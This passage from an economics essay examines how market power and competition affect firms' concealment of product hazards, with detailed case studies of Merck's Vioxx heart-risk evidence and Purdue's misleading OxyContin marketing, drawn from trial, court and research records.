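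Levin and colleagues also cite models that reach the opposite conclusion. Stivers, adapting earlier work by Dye and Sridhar, found that more firms or fiercer competition lead to more disclosure. In Dye and Sridhar's model, outsiders don't know whether a firm has any information to disclose. The same is true of many hazards, so these models may describe concealment better in this respect.

Competing firms may also keep quiet to avoid competing harder on price. Hotz and Xiao show that a firm may not reveal its product's quality even when disclosure is free, because better-informed buyers can become more sensitive to price, which lowers prices and profits for all the competing firms. Confidential settlements can also weaken price competition. A monopolist may pay to prove that it has no confidential settlements, but Daughety and Reinganum find that two rivals may prefer secrecy. If buyers can't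 see how safe the products are, each firm charges more to signal that its own is safe, and the higher prices soften the competition between them. Secrecy raises average profits if the two products are different enough, or if both are very likely to be safe.

### When rivals reveal what a seller leaves out

None of these arguments includes a rival that can expose the hazard. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between parties who want to influence a decision brings out all the relevant facts. If the buyer is well informed about the issues and suspicious of silence, competition may be unnecessary, because unravelling already brings out the facts. If the buyer is neither informed nor suspicious, competition isn't generally enough, but it can make up for the buyer's ignorance when the parties' interests are sufficiently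 opposed.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise Milgrom and Roberts's finding that the whole truth comes out if, whatever the truth is, somebody who can prove it wants it known. A brand-specific hazard meets this condition if a rival can prove it. A hazard shared by all brands doesn't, however many sellers there are, and neither does a fault that rivals can't discover.

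Gentzkow and Kamenica illustrate this last point with an example of two drug companies. Each company's drug works for 20 percent of patients, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Half of the patients always buy the more promising drug. The other half buy it only if it has more than a 50 percent chance of working for them. Each company can publish a test that shows each patient whether its own drug works for them.

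If neither company publishes a test, each sells to 25 percent of patients. If only one does, it sells to 20 percent and the other sells to 40 percent, because the patients its drug doesn't help go to the other company. If both publish, each sells to 34 percent. Each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so neither publishes, although each would sell more if both did. A single owner of the two drugs would publish both tests.

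If each company could also test its rival's drug, each would publish the other's results, and patients would learn everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is certain not to reduce the information buyers receive, whatever the sellers want, only if each seller could produce alone any information that all of them could produce together. They assume that tests are free and that results always become public, so firms in their model choose what to investigate but never hide a result.

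*Competitive Information Disclosure in Search Markets* models buyers who go from seller to seller to find a suitable product. If the sellers can coordinate, they may give buyers only as much information as a monopolist would.

Competition can also support other safeguards against concealment. *Everybody Out of the Pool* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1997) models firms that know how safe their products are and communicate it through prices and safety claims. Without punitive damages for misrepresentation, buyers often can't tell safe products from dangerous ones. The punitive damages needed to make prices reflect safety accurately are smaller with two firms than with one.

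*Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) considers markets with fixed prices, such as insured health care, in which buyers get only a rough indication of quality. A lone seller would cut quality if buyers always trusted it, so buyers sometimes refuse to buy. When there are more sellers, a seller that cuts quality is less likely to look like the best choice, so it gains less from the cut. Neither model lets a firm suppress evidence altogether, but both suggest that competition can discipline firms even when buyers know little.

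The table shows whether market power increases or reduces concealment or deception in the main models, and the assumption behind each result.

| Model | Effect of market power | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional safety model | No effect on safety | Buyers can see the risk |
| Hiding rule, fixed penalty | More concealment | Higher margins make disclosure costlier, and all else is equal |
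| Hiding rule, proportional penalty | No effect | The penalty rises in step with the cost of disclosure |
| Glaeser and Ujhelyi, shared hazard | More deception | Each firm's spending also benefits its rivals |
| Glaeser and Ujhelyi, brand-specific claims | Less deception | Buyers choose the firm that has misled them most |
| Shleifer | Less misconduct | Misconduct cuts costs, and owners pay for ethics out of profits |
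| Reputation argument | Less concealment | Customers leave a firm that is caught |
| Levin and colleagues | Less concealment | Proof is costly, and a single owner gains more from it |
| Milgrom and Roberts | More concealment | A rival can prove the hazard and gains by doing so |

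## Merck and Vioxx: what the trial and court records show

In theory, a rival that can prove a hazard and would gain by exposing it will do so. The painkiller Vioxx is a useful test of this because it competed closely with Celebrex throughout its five years on the market. Merck, one of the largest drug companies, launched Vioxx in May 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Drug companies usually settle lawsuits in private, but Merck at first fought every case. As a result, about 20 million pages of its internal documents became public, according to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* (2008).

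### The suspected heart risk and the VIGOR trial

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen can make the stomach bleed because they block COX-1, an enzyme that protects the stomach, as well as COX-2, an enzyme that helps produce pain signals. Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocks COX-2 and leaves COX-1 alone, so Merck hoped it would relieve pain without the bleeding.

In 1997, in a study funded by Merck, Garret FitzGerald of the University of Pennsylvania found that Vioxx interfered with a hormone that thins the blood and relaxes blood vessels. He worried that this would make patients more prone to clots. According to Prospect, Merck asked him to tone down his conclusion. The trials that Merck submitted for approval covered about 5,000 patients, and none of them set out to measure heart attacks. This omission was somewhat understandable, because stomach damage was the known drawback of such drugs.

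Merck ran a trial called VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research) to show that Vioxx was safer for the stomach. *Comparison of upper gastrointestinal toxicity of rofecoxib and naproxen* (Bombardier et al., 2000) reports the results. Researchers randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to take either 50 mg of Vioxx a day or a standard dose of naproxen, and followed them for a median of nine months. The two drugs worked equally well against arthritis. Vioxx patients had 2.1 ulcers, bleeds or similar events per 100 patient-years (100 people treated for one year), compared with 4.5 for naproxen patients.

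The VIGOR article reported heart attacks only as percentages, 0.4 percent on Vioxx and 0.1 percent on naproxen, and described the difference as a lower rate on naproxen. The counts were 17 and 4. The investigators suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't rule this out, but naproxen would have had to prevent about three in four heart attacks to explain the whole difference.

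The explanation made no difference for a patient choosing between the two drugs. Based on the full count of heart attacks, which came out later, treating 1,000 people for a year with Vioxx instead of naproxen meant about eight fewer severe stomach events and about six more heart attacks.

The full count was 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen 2005), an editorial in the journal that had published VIGOR, reported that the VIGOR article had left out three of the heart attacks among Vioxx patients. Citing a memo that lawyers had subpoenaed, the editorial concluded that at least two of the article's authors knew of the three cases four and a half months before publication. Including those cases raises the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.

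None of the three missing patients had a medical reason to take aspirin. This undermines the article's suggestion that the danger lay with high-risk patients who should have been taking it. Among patients with no medical reason to take aspirin, the corrected count is 12 heart attacks on Vioxx, up from 9, compared with 4 on naproxen. These numbers are still too small to settle whether Vioxx raised this group's risk relative to naproxen, since the relative risk could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.91 and 12.78.

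According to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance. Thomas Schnitzer, a VIGOR investigator from outside Merck, defended the omission in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said that an independent safety board had chosen the date, and that a fourfold and a fivefold risk are essentially the same. But the investigators went on counting stomach events for about two weeks after they stopped counting heart attacks, so the article left out harms from a period whose benefits it included.

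Curfman and colleagues also found that somebody had deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before submission. Schnitzer said the deleted table was empty.

A timeline in CMAJ shows that Merck did send the three cases to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in August 2000. The FDA published them in February 2001. The journal's editors learned of the cases that year but raised no public concern until December 2005, because they assumed the authors had heard of them too late to include them. The omission therefore misled doctors who relied on the article, but not the FDA.

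### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

A comparison with a placebo would have shown whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Tigar explains in *The Vioxx Litigation* that such a trial seemed unfeasible because it would have left people in pain without medication for months. But Merck was already comparing Vioxx with a placebo in people who weren't taking it for pain, to find out whether the drug could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease.

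*Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) uses documents from the lawsuits to reconstruct what Merck knew about deaths in these trials. Trial 078 enrolled 1,457 people with mild cognitive impairment, and trial 091 enrolled 692 people with possible or probable Alzheimer's. In each trial, half the participants took 25 mg of Vioxx a day and half took a placebo.

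In an internal memo of 8 April 2001, a Merck statistician combined the two trials and counted 34 deaths among 1,069 Vioxx patients and 12 among 1,078 placebo patients. After adjustment for age and sex, Vioxx patients died at about three times the rate of placebo patients (hazard ratio 2.99, plausible range 1.55 to 5.77), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Merck's safety report to the FDA in July 2001 listed 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo, and concluded that these deaths did not point to a specific increased risk.

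The two sets of figures differ because Merck counted deaths in two ways. The April memo used an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the placebo, whether or not they kept taking their pills. The July report mostly used an on-treatment analysis, which counts only events that occur while patients are taking their pills or shortly afterwards. Suppose a patient on Vioxx develops chest pains, stops taking the pills in March and dies in May. An intention-to-treat analysis counts the death, but an on-treatment analysis with a 14-day limit leaves it out.

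On-treatment analysis can be the better way to detect a harm that ends when the patient stops taking the drug. But if the harm persists, or drives patients to drop out, the method makes the drug look safer than it is. In trial 078, Cardiovascular Business' *AIM* reported, 23 patients died after stopping Vioxx, compared with 9 after stopping placebo.

The gap between Vioxx and placebo deaths narrowed in both trials. In trial 078, the 14-day limit cut the Vioxx deaths from 21 to 15 and left the placebo deaths at 9. In trial 091, Merck counted deaths for three months after the trial had ended, which raised the Vioxx deaths from 13 to 14 and the placebo deaths from 3 to 8. Psaty and Kronmal note that the July report didn't explain clearly how Merck arrived at its counts.

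| Analysis | Deaths counted | Vioxx | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal memo, April 2001 | All patients by assigned group | 34 of 1,069 | 12 of 1,078 |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | Trial 078: up to 14 days after stopping treatment. Trial 091: up to 3 months after the trial ended | 29 of 1,067 | 17 of 1,075 |
| Kronmal's later analysis of the complete data | All patients by assigned group | 57 of 1,069 | 29 of 1,074 |

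The choice of method doesn't fully explain Merck's position. Slides that the company circulated for an internal meeting in November 2001 combined these two trials with a third, trial 126. They showed a death rate on Vioxx 2.43 times the placebo rate in the on-treatment analysis and 2.56 times in the intention-to-treat analysis.

The FDA saw a problem even in the July figures. On 5 December 2001 it asked Merck whether the people overseeing trial 078 knew about the excess deaths in trial 091, and whether they had commented on the ethics of continuing. Merck replied that the differences were small and most consistent with chance. It also disclosed that trial 078 had no independent safety board, and that the company had not shown the data to the ethics committees at the trial sites because it did not believe there was a safety issue.

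Trial 078 continued for about two more years, during which 20 more people died on Vioxx and 12 on placebo. Psaty and Kronmal believe that a safety board would have stopped the trial early, partly because Vioxx patients were also developing Alzheimer's more often than those on placebo. Kronmal analysed the complete data and found that Vioxx had roughly doubled the overall death rate. There were 21 deaths from heart disease on Vioxx and 6 on placebo, and almost no difference in deaths from cancer. The articles on the two trials, published in 2004 and 2005, gave some death counts without any statistical test and described the drug as well tolerated.

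Kronmal had been a paid expert for people suing Merck. Psaty had not, and both worked only from public documents. Merck called the claim that it had misrepresented the deaths "just plain wrong" and said it had given the FDA complete mortality data. Psaty and Kronmal agree that the FDA received the intention-to-treat data in 2003, though without detailed analysis or comment. They charge that Merck withheld its own analysis for about two years while millions of people took the drug. This is a stronger case of hiding known evidence than the VIGOR article, because the FDA had asked about the deaths that the analysis covered.

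A separate dispute concerns how Merck classified one death. Prospect describes a 73-year-old woman who died in another Vioxx trial after telling her son that she had chest pain. The Merck scientist responsible thought a heart attack was the most likely cause. A senior colleague wrote that he would prefer "unknown cause of death so that we don't raise concerns", and Merck reported the death that way. The company later said the concern was that people would ask why it hadn't identified the heart attack immediately.

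### What Merck told doctors

Doctors could have learned of the heart risk as early as March 2000, when Merck announced the VIGOR results, but sales still rose. *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005), a memo by a Democratic congressman to his party's members of a House committee, attributes this partly to Merck's sales force of more than 3,000 people. The memo draws on more than 20,000 pages of documents that Merck gave the committee.

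In February 2001 a panel of FDA advisers voted that doctors should be told about the heart risks found in VIGOR. Merck then instructed its representatives not to bring up the panel or the trial and, if a doctor asked about the trial, to say that they couldn't discuss it. After the *New York Times* reported on the danger in May 2001, Merck told representatives to say that patients on other anti-inflammatory drugs were eight times as likely to die of cardiovascular causes as patients on Vioxx. The FDA considered the data behind this claim unsuitable for judging safety. The instruction went out weeks after Merck's statistician found three times as many deaths on Vioxx as on placebo, although the people who wrote it may not have known about the finding.

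Merck also pressured critics. Prospect cites an internal list, probably from 2000, that labelled some sceptical doctors "neutralised" and recommended discrediting one of them. Merck offered others paid speaking engagements. James Fries, a professor of medicine at Stanford, complained to Merck in 2001 that its staff were approaching critics' superiors and threatening to withdraw research funding.

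After months of negotiation between the FDA and Merck, a new label appeared only in April 2002. It mentioned the VIGOR heart findings but described their significance as "unknown", a word Merck told its representatives to emphasise. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, a letter on the company's behalf, Heinley (2006) maintained that Merck's marketing had given balanced and accurate information about the drug's benefits and risks.

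### The APPROVe trial and the withdrawal

Merck stopped selling Vioxx because of evidence from a trial it ran to find a new use for the drug. The trial, APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx), compared Vioxx with a placebo to test whether three years on the drug would prevent growths in the bowel from recurring. In September 2004 the safety board recommended stopping the trial because patients on Vioxx were having significantly more heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September, a week after one of the researchers telephoned with the news.

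This is the best evidence in Merck's favour. A company determined to hide the risk no matter what would hardly have run a long placebo-controlled trial with an independent safety board, and the FDA had not ordered a withdrawal. But the VIGOR results were four and a half years old by then. Merck also maintained that APPROVe was the first clear evidence of the risk from a placebo-controlled trial. *Under-reporting of cardiovascular events in the rofecoxib Alzheimer disease studies* disputes this. It reanalyses deaths from heart attacks, strokes and other clots in the three Alzheimer's trials, all of which had ended by April 2003. Counting only the deaths that reviewers had confirmed at the time, it finds that Vioxx more than tripled them.

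Merck announced that the extra risk began at 18 months of treatment, which would have helped it in court against people who had taken Vioxx for less time. MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity* reports a longer follow-up, published in 2008. The numbers were too small to show exactly when the risk began, but they were compatible with an early rise that lasted for about a year after patients stopped taking the drug.

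### The settlement and the guilty plea

In August 2005, the first jury to decide a Vioxx lawsuit awarded $253 million to the widow of a Texas man, though state law limited the $229 million in punitive damages to $26.1 million. Merck then won 12 of the next 17 jury trials, according to Prospect. These verdicts are weak evidence of whether Merck hid the risk, because each plaintiff also had to show that Vioxx had caused a particular heart attack, and many older people have heart attacks without taking the drug. In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the remaining claims, which came from about 50,000 people.

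The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion* sets out the terms of the 2011 resolution, under which Merck paid $950 million. Merck agreed to plead guilty to one misdemeanour, promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, and to pay a criminal fine of about $322 million. The other $628 million settled civil claims, including allegations that its representatives had made misleading statements about heart safety to increase sales. Merck did not admit those allegations, and its guilty plea did not cover them.

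### Merck's market power and the payoff from delay

At the end of 2001, Vioxx was Merck's second-biggest seller and had 12 years left on its patent. US sales had reached about $2 billion, and total sales were $2.5 billion in 2003. Despite the patent, patients could switch to Celebrex or older painkillers, and naproxen had worked just as well against arthritis in VIGOR. Waxman cites research suggesting that many, if not most, Vioxx patients had a low risk of stomach problems and would have done well on standard drugs.

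Merck could therefore charge more than the makers of older drugs only while doctors believed Vioxx was safer. A heart warning threatened that belief. Unlike the hospital with the faulty records software, Merck's customers could switch at the next prescription, and Merck would lose a large profit on each lost sale. The case suggests that a firm has the most reason to hide a hazard when its market power depends on a reputation for safety.

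Competition may also have added to the pressure. At the first trial, the widow's lawyer, Mark Lanier, cited evidence that several of Merck's other drugs were losing patent protection in 2000 and 2001, which made Vioxx more important to the company.

The settlement and the 2011 payments together came to $5.8 billion, a little over two years of sales at the 2003 rate. Merck sold Vioxx for four and a half years after the VIGOR results. An honest warning in 2000 wouldn't have ended all those sales, and injured patients might have won some compensation even if Merck had disclosed the risk, so the comparison can't show that the delay was profitable. But it shows why the eventual penalties may not have deterred the delay.

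### Celebrex and the incentive to stay silent

Pfizer, which sold Celebrex, had an obvious reason to publicise the Vioxx heart attacks, and some doctors who noticed the VIGOR figures prescribed Celebrex instead. But Merck had a direct comparison of the two drugs in its files, which Pfizer had not seen and so could not publicise. According to Prospect, this 450-patient trial in 2001 found that Vioxx relieved pain no better than Celebrex, and that eight people on Vioxx had minor cardiovascular problems, compared with two on Celebrex. A Merck scientist urged colleagues to keep the result "VERY TIGHT", and the company left the cardiovascular findings out of its next update to the FDA.

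But Celebrex blocks the same enzyme. When FitzGerald suggested that Merck and a competitor examine the heart risk, both refused. *ADAPT* (Nissen, 2006) reports that on 17 December 2004, eleven weeks after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Pfizer announced that it was ending its trial of Celebrex against bowel growths because Celebrex had also significantly raised the rate of cardiovascular events.

The maker of Celebrex also has a poor record of reporting its own data. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, 2011) reports that Pfizer denied at a 2005 FDA hearing that Celebrex caused heart attacks, although the company had unpublished evidence to the contrary. It also describes two important trials, funded by Pharmacia, that seemed to show fewer stomach ulcers on Celebrex. The publications gave six-month results, but the trials ran longer, and the originally planned analysis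 found no advantage.

All this fits the model of a shared hazard, in which rivals have little reason to correct a false belief that benefits them too, but it doesn't prove that Pfizer stayed silent for that reason. Waxman's committee received no documents from Pfizer about Celebrex, and he says he cannot tell whether Merck behaved worse than other drug companies. Doctors' reactions would also affect whether Pfizer had more to gain from new customers than to lose from doubts about COX-2 drugs. *An observational study of the discrediting of COX-2 NSAIDs in Australia* notes that, after the withdrawal, doctors in some countries treated the danger as common to the whole class, while others did not.

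The main warnings came from university researchers such as FitzGerald, the FDA's advisers, and three cardiologists who questioned the safety of COX-2 drugs in a medical journal in August 2001. A strong competitor did not prevent the concealment, but it gave doctors an alternative when they became suspicious.

### How outsiders could have found the risk sooner

The usual way to detect side effects is to collect reports from doctors and patients who suspect a drug. This works badly for heart attacks, which are common enough that few people would think to blame a painkiller. In the World Health Organization's database, the first report of a heart attack with Vioxx as the suspect arrived in late 2003, and the reports did not reach the usual warning threshold until the last quarter of 2004, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

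Medical records could have given an earlier warning. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) searched the records of British general practitioners and found 3,218 people who had taken Vioxx and then had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They compared these patients with 10,745 similar Vioxx users without such an event, and found that current users had an 18 percent higher risk than people who had stopped more than six months earlier. They also compared each patient's use of Vioxx in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods, which removes fixed differences between people, and found an 83 percent higher risk.

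Moslemzadeh and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only the records available at the end of each of the first five years after Vioxx went on sale in Britain in May 1999. The comparison of patients with themselves showed a clear risk after two years, and the comparison with other users showed one after three. The two-year result may be too strong, because comparing patients with themselves exaggerates the risk when prescriptions are rising, and sales were still growing then. The researchers also knew which danger to look for, whereas a regulator in 2001 would have had to choose among many possible side effects.

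Medical records would have given outsiders evidence that did not depend on Merck and that no one could have attributed to naproxen protecting the heart. They would not have revealed the risk before Merck knew of it, because the second anniversary of the British launch came in May 2001, a month after Merck's internal analysis of the Alzheimer's trials.

In 2007, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which requires companies to register most clinical trials of new drugs, from phase 2 onwards, and to submit their findings to a public database. The law was meant to close gaps like the one left by Trial 126, the third Alzheimer's trial, which Merck stopped in March 2001 without ever publishing its details.

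Outside researchers can use such results to find a drug's hazards, as they did with GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug rosiglitazone. In 2004 New York's attorney general accused the company of concealing harms from an antidepressant, and it agreed in a settlement to post the results of its trials. Gøtzsche describes how independent researchers then combined 42 rosiglitazone trials, 27 of them unpublished, and found in 2007 that the drug caused heart attacks.

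A database of results would have helped less with trials 078 and 091, because their published articles did include death counts but Merck had left out the analysis needed to interpret them. After the law took effect, Psaty and Kronmal called for independent safety boards in all large trials and for independent investigators to run company-funded trials. Gøtzsche went further in 2011 and argued that companies should have to share the full data, because a regulator that receives tens of thousands of pages about a drug has to trust the company's own summaries.

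## Purdue and OxyContin: what the plea agreements and later studies show

The Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, admitted misleading doctors about the addiction risk of the painkiller OxyContin. Merck never made such an admission about the heart risk of Vioxx. In May 2007 Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin (selling it with false or misleading labelling) with intent to defraud or mislead. The company and the prosecutors signed an *Agreed Statement of Facts*, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia, which covers December 1995 to June 2001. OxyContin brought in about $2.8 billion in that period.

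### What Purdue told doctors about addiction

OxyContin is a tablet of oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine, that releases the drug over 12 hours. Other companies already sold oxycodone in ordinary tablets, which patients took about every six hours. Purdue's trials had shown that its tablet was as safe and effective as the ordinary ones, but none had shown that it was less addictive or harder to abuse. An FDA reviewer wrote in October 1995, "I would not allow a 'better' claim," and some Purdue staff saw the review.

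Purdue's market research had already suggested how valuable such a claim would be. In early 1995 the company obtained the results of focus groups in which 40 doctors discussed using OxyContin for pain not caused by cancer. Some worried about addiction, and the research identified the potential for abuse as the drug's biggest drawback.

OxyContin's package insert, which the FDA had approved, stated that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue told its sales representatives to use this sentence. Some of them told doctors it meant that OxyContin caused no euphoria, was less addictive than ordinary opioids and could help to "weed out" addicts.

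OxyContin releases oxycodone slowly only if the tablet stays whole. Purdue's own study had shown that a drug abuser could crush a 10 mg tablet, stir it into water and draw about 68 percent of the oxycodone into a syringe. The company nevertheless taught its representatives that extracting the drug for injection was harder with OxyContin.

Purdue had also planned to advertise that OxyContin caused "fewer peaks and valleys" in blood levels than ordinary oxycodone. The FDA's advertising office suggested graphing both drugs together so that readers could judge the claim, and in January 1996 Purdue replied that it had deleted the claim. But in December 1998, a pharmacist Purdue had hired to train all its district sales managers used a drawing instead of the trial data and falsely said that smoother blood levels meant less euphoria and less abuse. From about 1999, some new sales representatives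 drew their own versions of the drawing during training, and some representatives used similar graphs with doctors.

Purdue staff also did not correct many doctors' mistaken belief that oxycodone was weaker than morphine. In May 1997, some supervisors and employees stated that they knew of this belief and did not want to change it. *Purdue Pharma Reportedly Knew Doctors Underestimated OxyContin's Strength* (Sherman, 2019) describes emails between company executives and Richard Sackler, a member of the family that owned Purdue. The emails indicate that the belief was helping sales.

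### The withdrawal data

The best evidence that Purdue hid a known hazard concerns a trial in which osteoarthritis patients took low doses of OxyContin with scheduled breaks. Patients who are physically dependent on an opioid may feel restless, anxious or sick when they stop taking it.

In January 1997 Purdue told the FDA that 28 patients, or 26 percent, had recorded symptoms such as nervousness and insomnia during the breaks, but that no investigator had reported a withdrawal syndrome. In February 1999 a British affiliate sent Purdue staff a list of eight patients in the trial whose symptoms might have come from withdrawal. The affiliate warned that some symptoms might be returning pain, but it called withdrawal "a concern" and advised that over-reporting was safer than under-reporting.

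Purdue staff helped draft the article on the trial. The article appeared in a medical journal in March 2000. It described two patients who had withdrawal symptoms after stopping daily doses of 60 or 70 mg, and concluded that patients taking less than 60 mg a day could stop without tapering the dose. Two months later, Purdue's medical department reported a patient who could not stop taking 20 mg a day without withdrawal symptoms, and at least three calls about withdrawal in two days. In June the company sent the article to its entire sales force, with a "marketing tip" that repeated the claim about low doses.

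In February 2001 a review of the trial data listed 11 patients with possible withdrawal symptoms. An employee asked a supervisor whether to write this up or whether it would "add to the current negative press". The supervisor advised against writing it up. Over the next four and a half months Purdue sent its representatives another 10,615 copies of the article.

The symptoms were ambiguous, and the FDA had received the count of 28 patients. But Purdue staff had a list of possible withdrawal cases before the article came out, and chose not to publish a longer list after doctors had begun to rely on the article. The article has never been retracted, and in 2026 the journal, now called JAMA Internal Medicine, again refused a petition to withdraw it, according to Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal won't retract oxycodone paper despite author request, citing no 'falsification'*. One author had told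 a grand jury that he had not received all the relevant information. He signed the petition but then changed his mind, saying that the article was accurate and mentioned the possibility of dependence.

### The penalties in 2007

Purdue and three of its executives agreed to pay $634.5 million, according to *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia, 2007). That was less than a quarter of OxyContin's revenue, not profit, in the period. Only $500,000 of it was a fine. Most of the rest was a $276.1 million forfeiture and payments to settle civil claims.

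Purdue's president, chief legal officer and former chief scientific officer pleaded guilty to misdemeanours. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the executives knew about the offence, because the law holds "responsible corporate officers" liable if they had the authority to prevent or correct it. The executives did not agree that they had known all the facts. In *United States v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc*, Judge James Jones called the question of prison a close one, but he accepted a deal without it because the government had not proved knowledge. The agreed facts therefore establish what "certain supervisors and employees" knew, but not how far up the company that knowledge went.

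Jones also noted that courts had repeatedly rejected injured patients' lawsuits because the patients could not prove that Purdue's false statements had caused their injuries. A patient would have had to show that a representative misled their doctor and that the doctor would otherwise have prescribed something else. This lowered the expected cost of misleading doctors.

### The 2020 plea

In October 2020, Purdue Pharma itself agreed to plead guilty to misleading the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and paying illegal kickbacks. The DEA limits how much companies can make of each controlled drug in a year, and it relies partly on the companies' own figures for legitimate prescriptions.

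From 2002 Purdue required its representatives to report signs that a doctor was supplying abusers, such as long queues, patients who had travelled far and very short consultations. Senior staff reviewed these reports and kept a list, called "Region Zero", of doctors the representatives should stop visiting. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Purdue Pharma L.P* (2020), the company admitted that it gave the DEA sales figures to support its quota requests without mentioning that Region Zero doctors had written more than 1.4 million of the OxyContin prescriptions. It also failed to report fully on more than 100 prescribers its own programme had flagged, and kept visiting them after it had enough information to stop. A federal prosecutor quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* said that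 Purdue's lies to the DEA had raised the amount it could sell.

Purdue paid kickbacks to two doctors and to Practice Fusion, a supplier of free electronic medical records. The doctors received speaking fees and other sums, partly to induce them to prescribe more of Purdue's opioids. Practice Fusion received $959,700 for a program that prompted doctors to assess patients' pain. A Purdue marketing employee had estimated the return on this investment from extra prescriptions. The kickbacks were corrupt but did not in themselves hide a hazard, whereas the misleading figures hid one by keeping from the DEA evidence that Purdue had gathered about where its drug was going.

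The first penalty did not deter the conduct in the second case, which began in about May 2007, the month of the first guilty pleas, and lasted until 2017.

### The sentence, the bankruptcy and Knoa Pharma

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits, and its sentencing had to wait for a plan to pay its creditors. The Supreme Court rejected the first plan because it would have protected the Sackler family, Purdue's owners, even from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to give up their claims. Under the revised plan, creditors can keep their claims against the family if they accept a smaller payment.

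On 28 April 2026 Judge Madeline Cox Arleo, of the federal court in New Jersey, imposed the sentence that Purdue and the government had negotiated. She called the company's conduct a "purposeful, intentional and sophisticated crime scheme", as Mulvihill (2026) reports in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*. Prosecutors charged no individuals. The terms were a $3.54 billion fine, a $2 billion forfeiture and a $2.8 billion civil claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Purdue Pharma's $5.5 Billion Criminal Plea Deal Approved by Judge* (2026). The federal government agreed to collect $225 million of this, less than 3 percent, so that more money would go to other creditors.

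Purdue's bankruptcy plan took effect on 1 May 2026. Davis Polk, the law firm that represented Purdue, reports in *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* that creditors will receive about $7.4 billion in cash, including up to $865 million for individual victims. The Sacklers will contribute a maximum of between $6.5 billion and $7 billion within 15 years, and have paid the first $1.5 billion. Mulvihill reports that they received about $10.7 billion from Purdue between 2008 and 2018, though they say that nearly half of it went on taxes for the business.

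Purdue's opioid business now belongs to Knoa Pharma, a new company that is owned by a non-profit foundation and doesn't have to maximise profits. An independent monitor checks that Knoa obeys limits on how it sells opioids, and Knoa also supplies drugs that reverse overdoses. It appointed Michael Goettler as chief executive from 6 July (Knoa Pharma, 2026). Purdue also agreed to make millions of its internal documents public, which may show more about what its senior managers knew.

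Bankruptcy limits the penalty a firm can expect for hiding a hazard, because the firm cannot pay more than it has. Its owners may also have taken out much of the profit by the time the penalty is due.

### How the launch affected overdose deaths

The pleas establish that Purdue misled doctors, but not how many deaths this caused. Purdue launched OxyContin nationwide in 1996, when doctors were already becoming more willing to prescribe opioids, so it is hard to isolate the drug's effect. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) addressed this problem by comparing states with different prescription rules.

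California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe strong opioids on a state-issued triplicate form. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another, and the third went to a state agency that looked for irregular prescribing. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Purdue's market researchers found that few doctors in these states would prescribe OxyContin, and recommended promoting it only elsewhere. By 2000, the other states were receiving more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as these five.

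Before OxyContin's launch, overdose deaths followed similar trends in the five states with triplicate prescription forms and in the other states, though the rate was higher in the five. After the launch, deaths rose much faster in the other states, and Alpert and colleagues attribute the extra rise to the launch. For example, if deaths per 100,000 people had risen by 2 in the states with the forms and by 5 in the others, the estimated effect would be 3 deaths per 100,000.

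| Period | Extra overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people in states without the forms | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

From 1996 to 2017, the states without the forms would have had 34 percent fewer overdose deaths and 45 percent fewer opioid deaths if they had required the forms when OxyContin appeared. Many of the later deaths involved heroin and fentanyl. Alpert and colleagues also link these deaths to OxyContin's launch, because people who were abusing the drug switched to heroin after Purdue made the tablets harder to crush in 2010.

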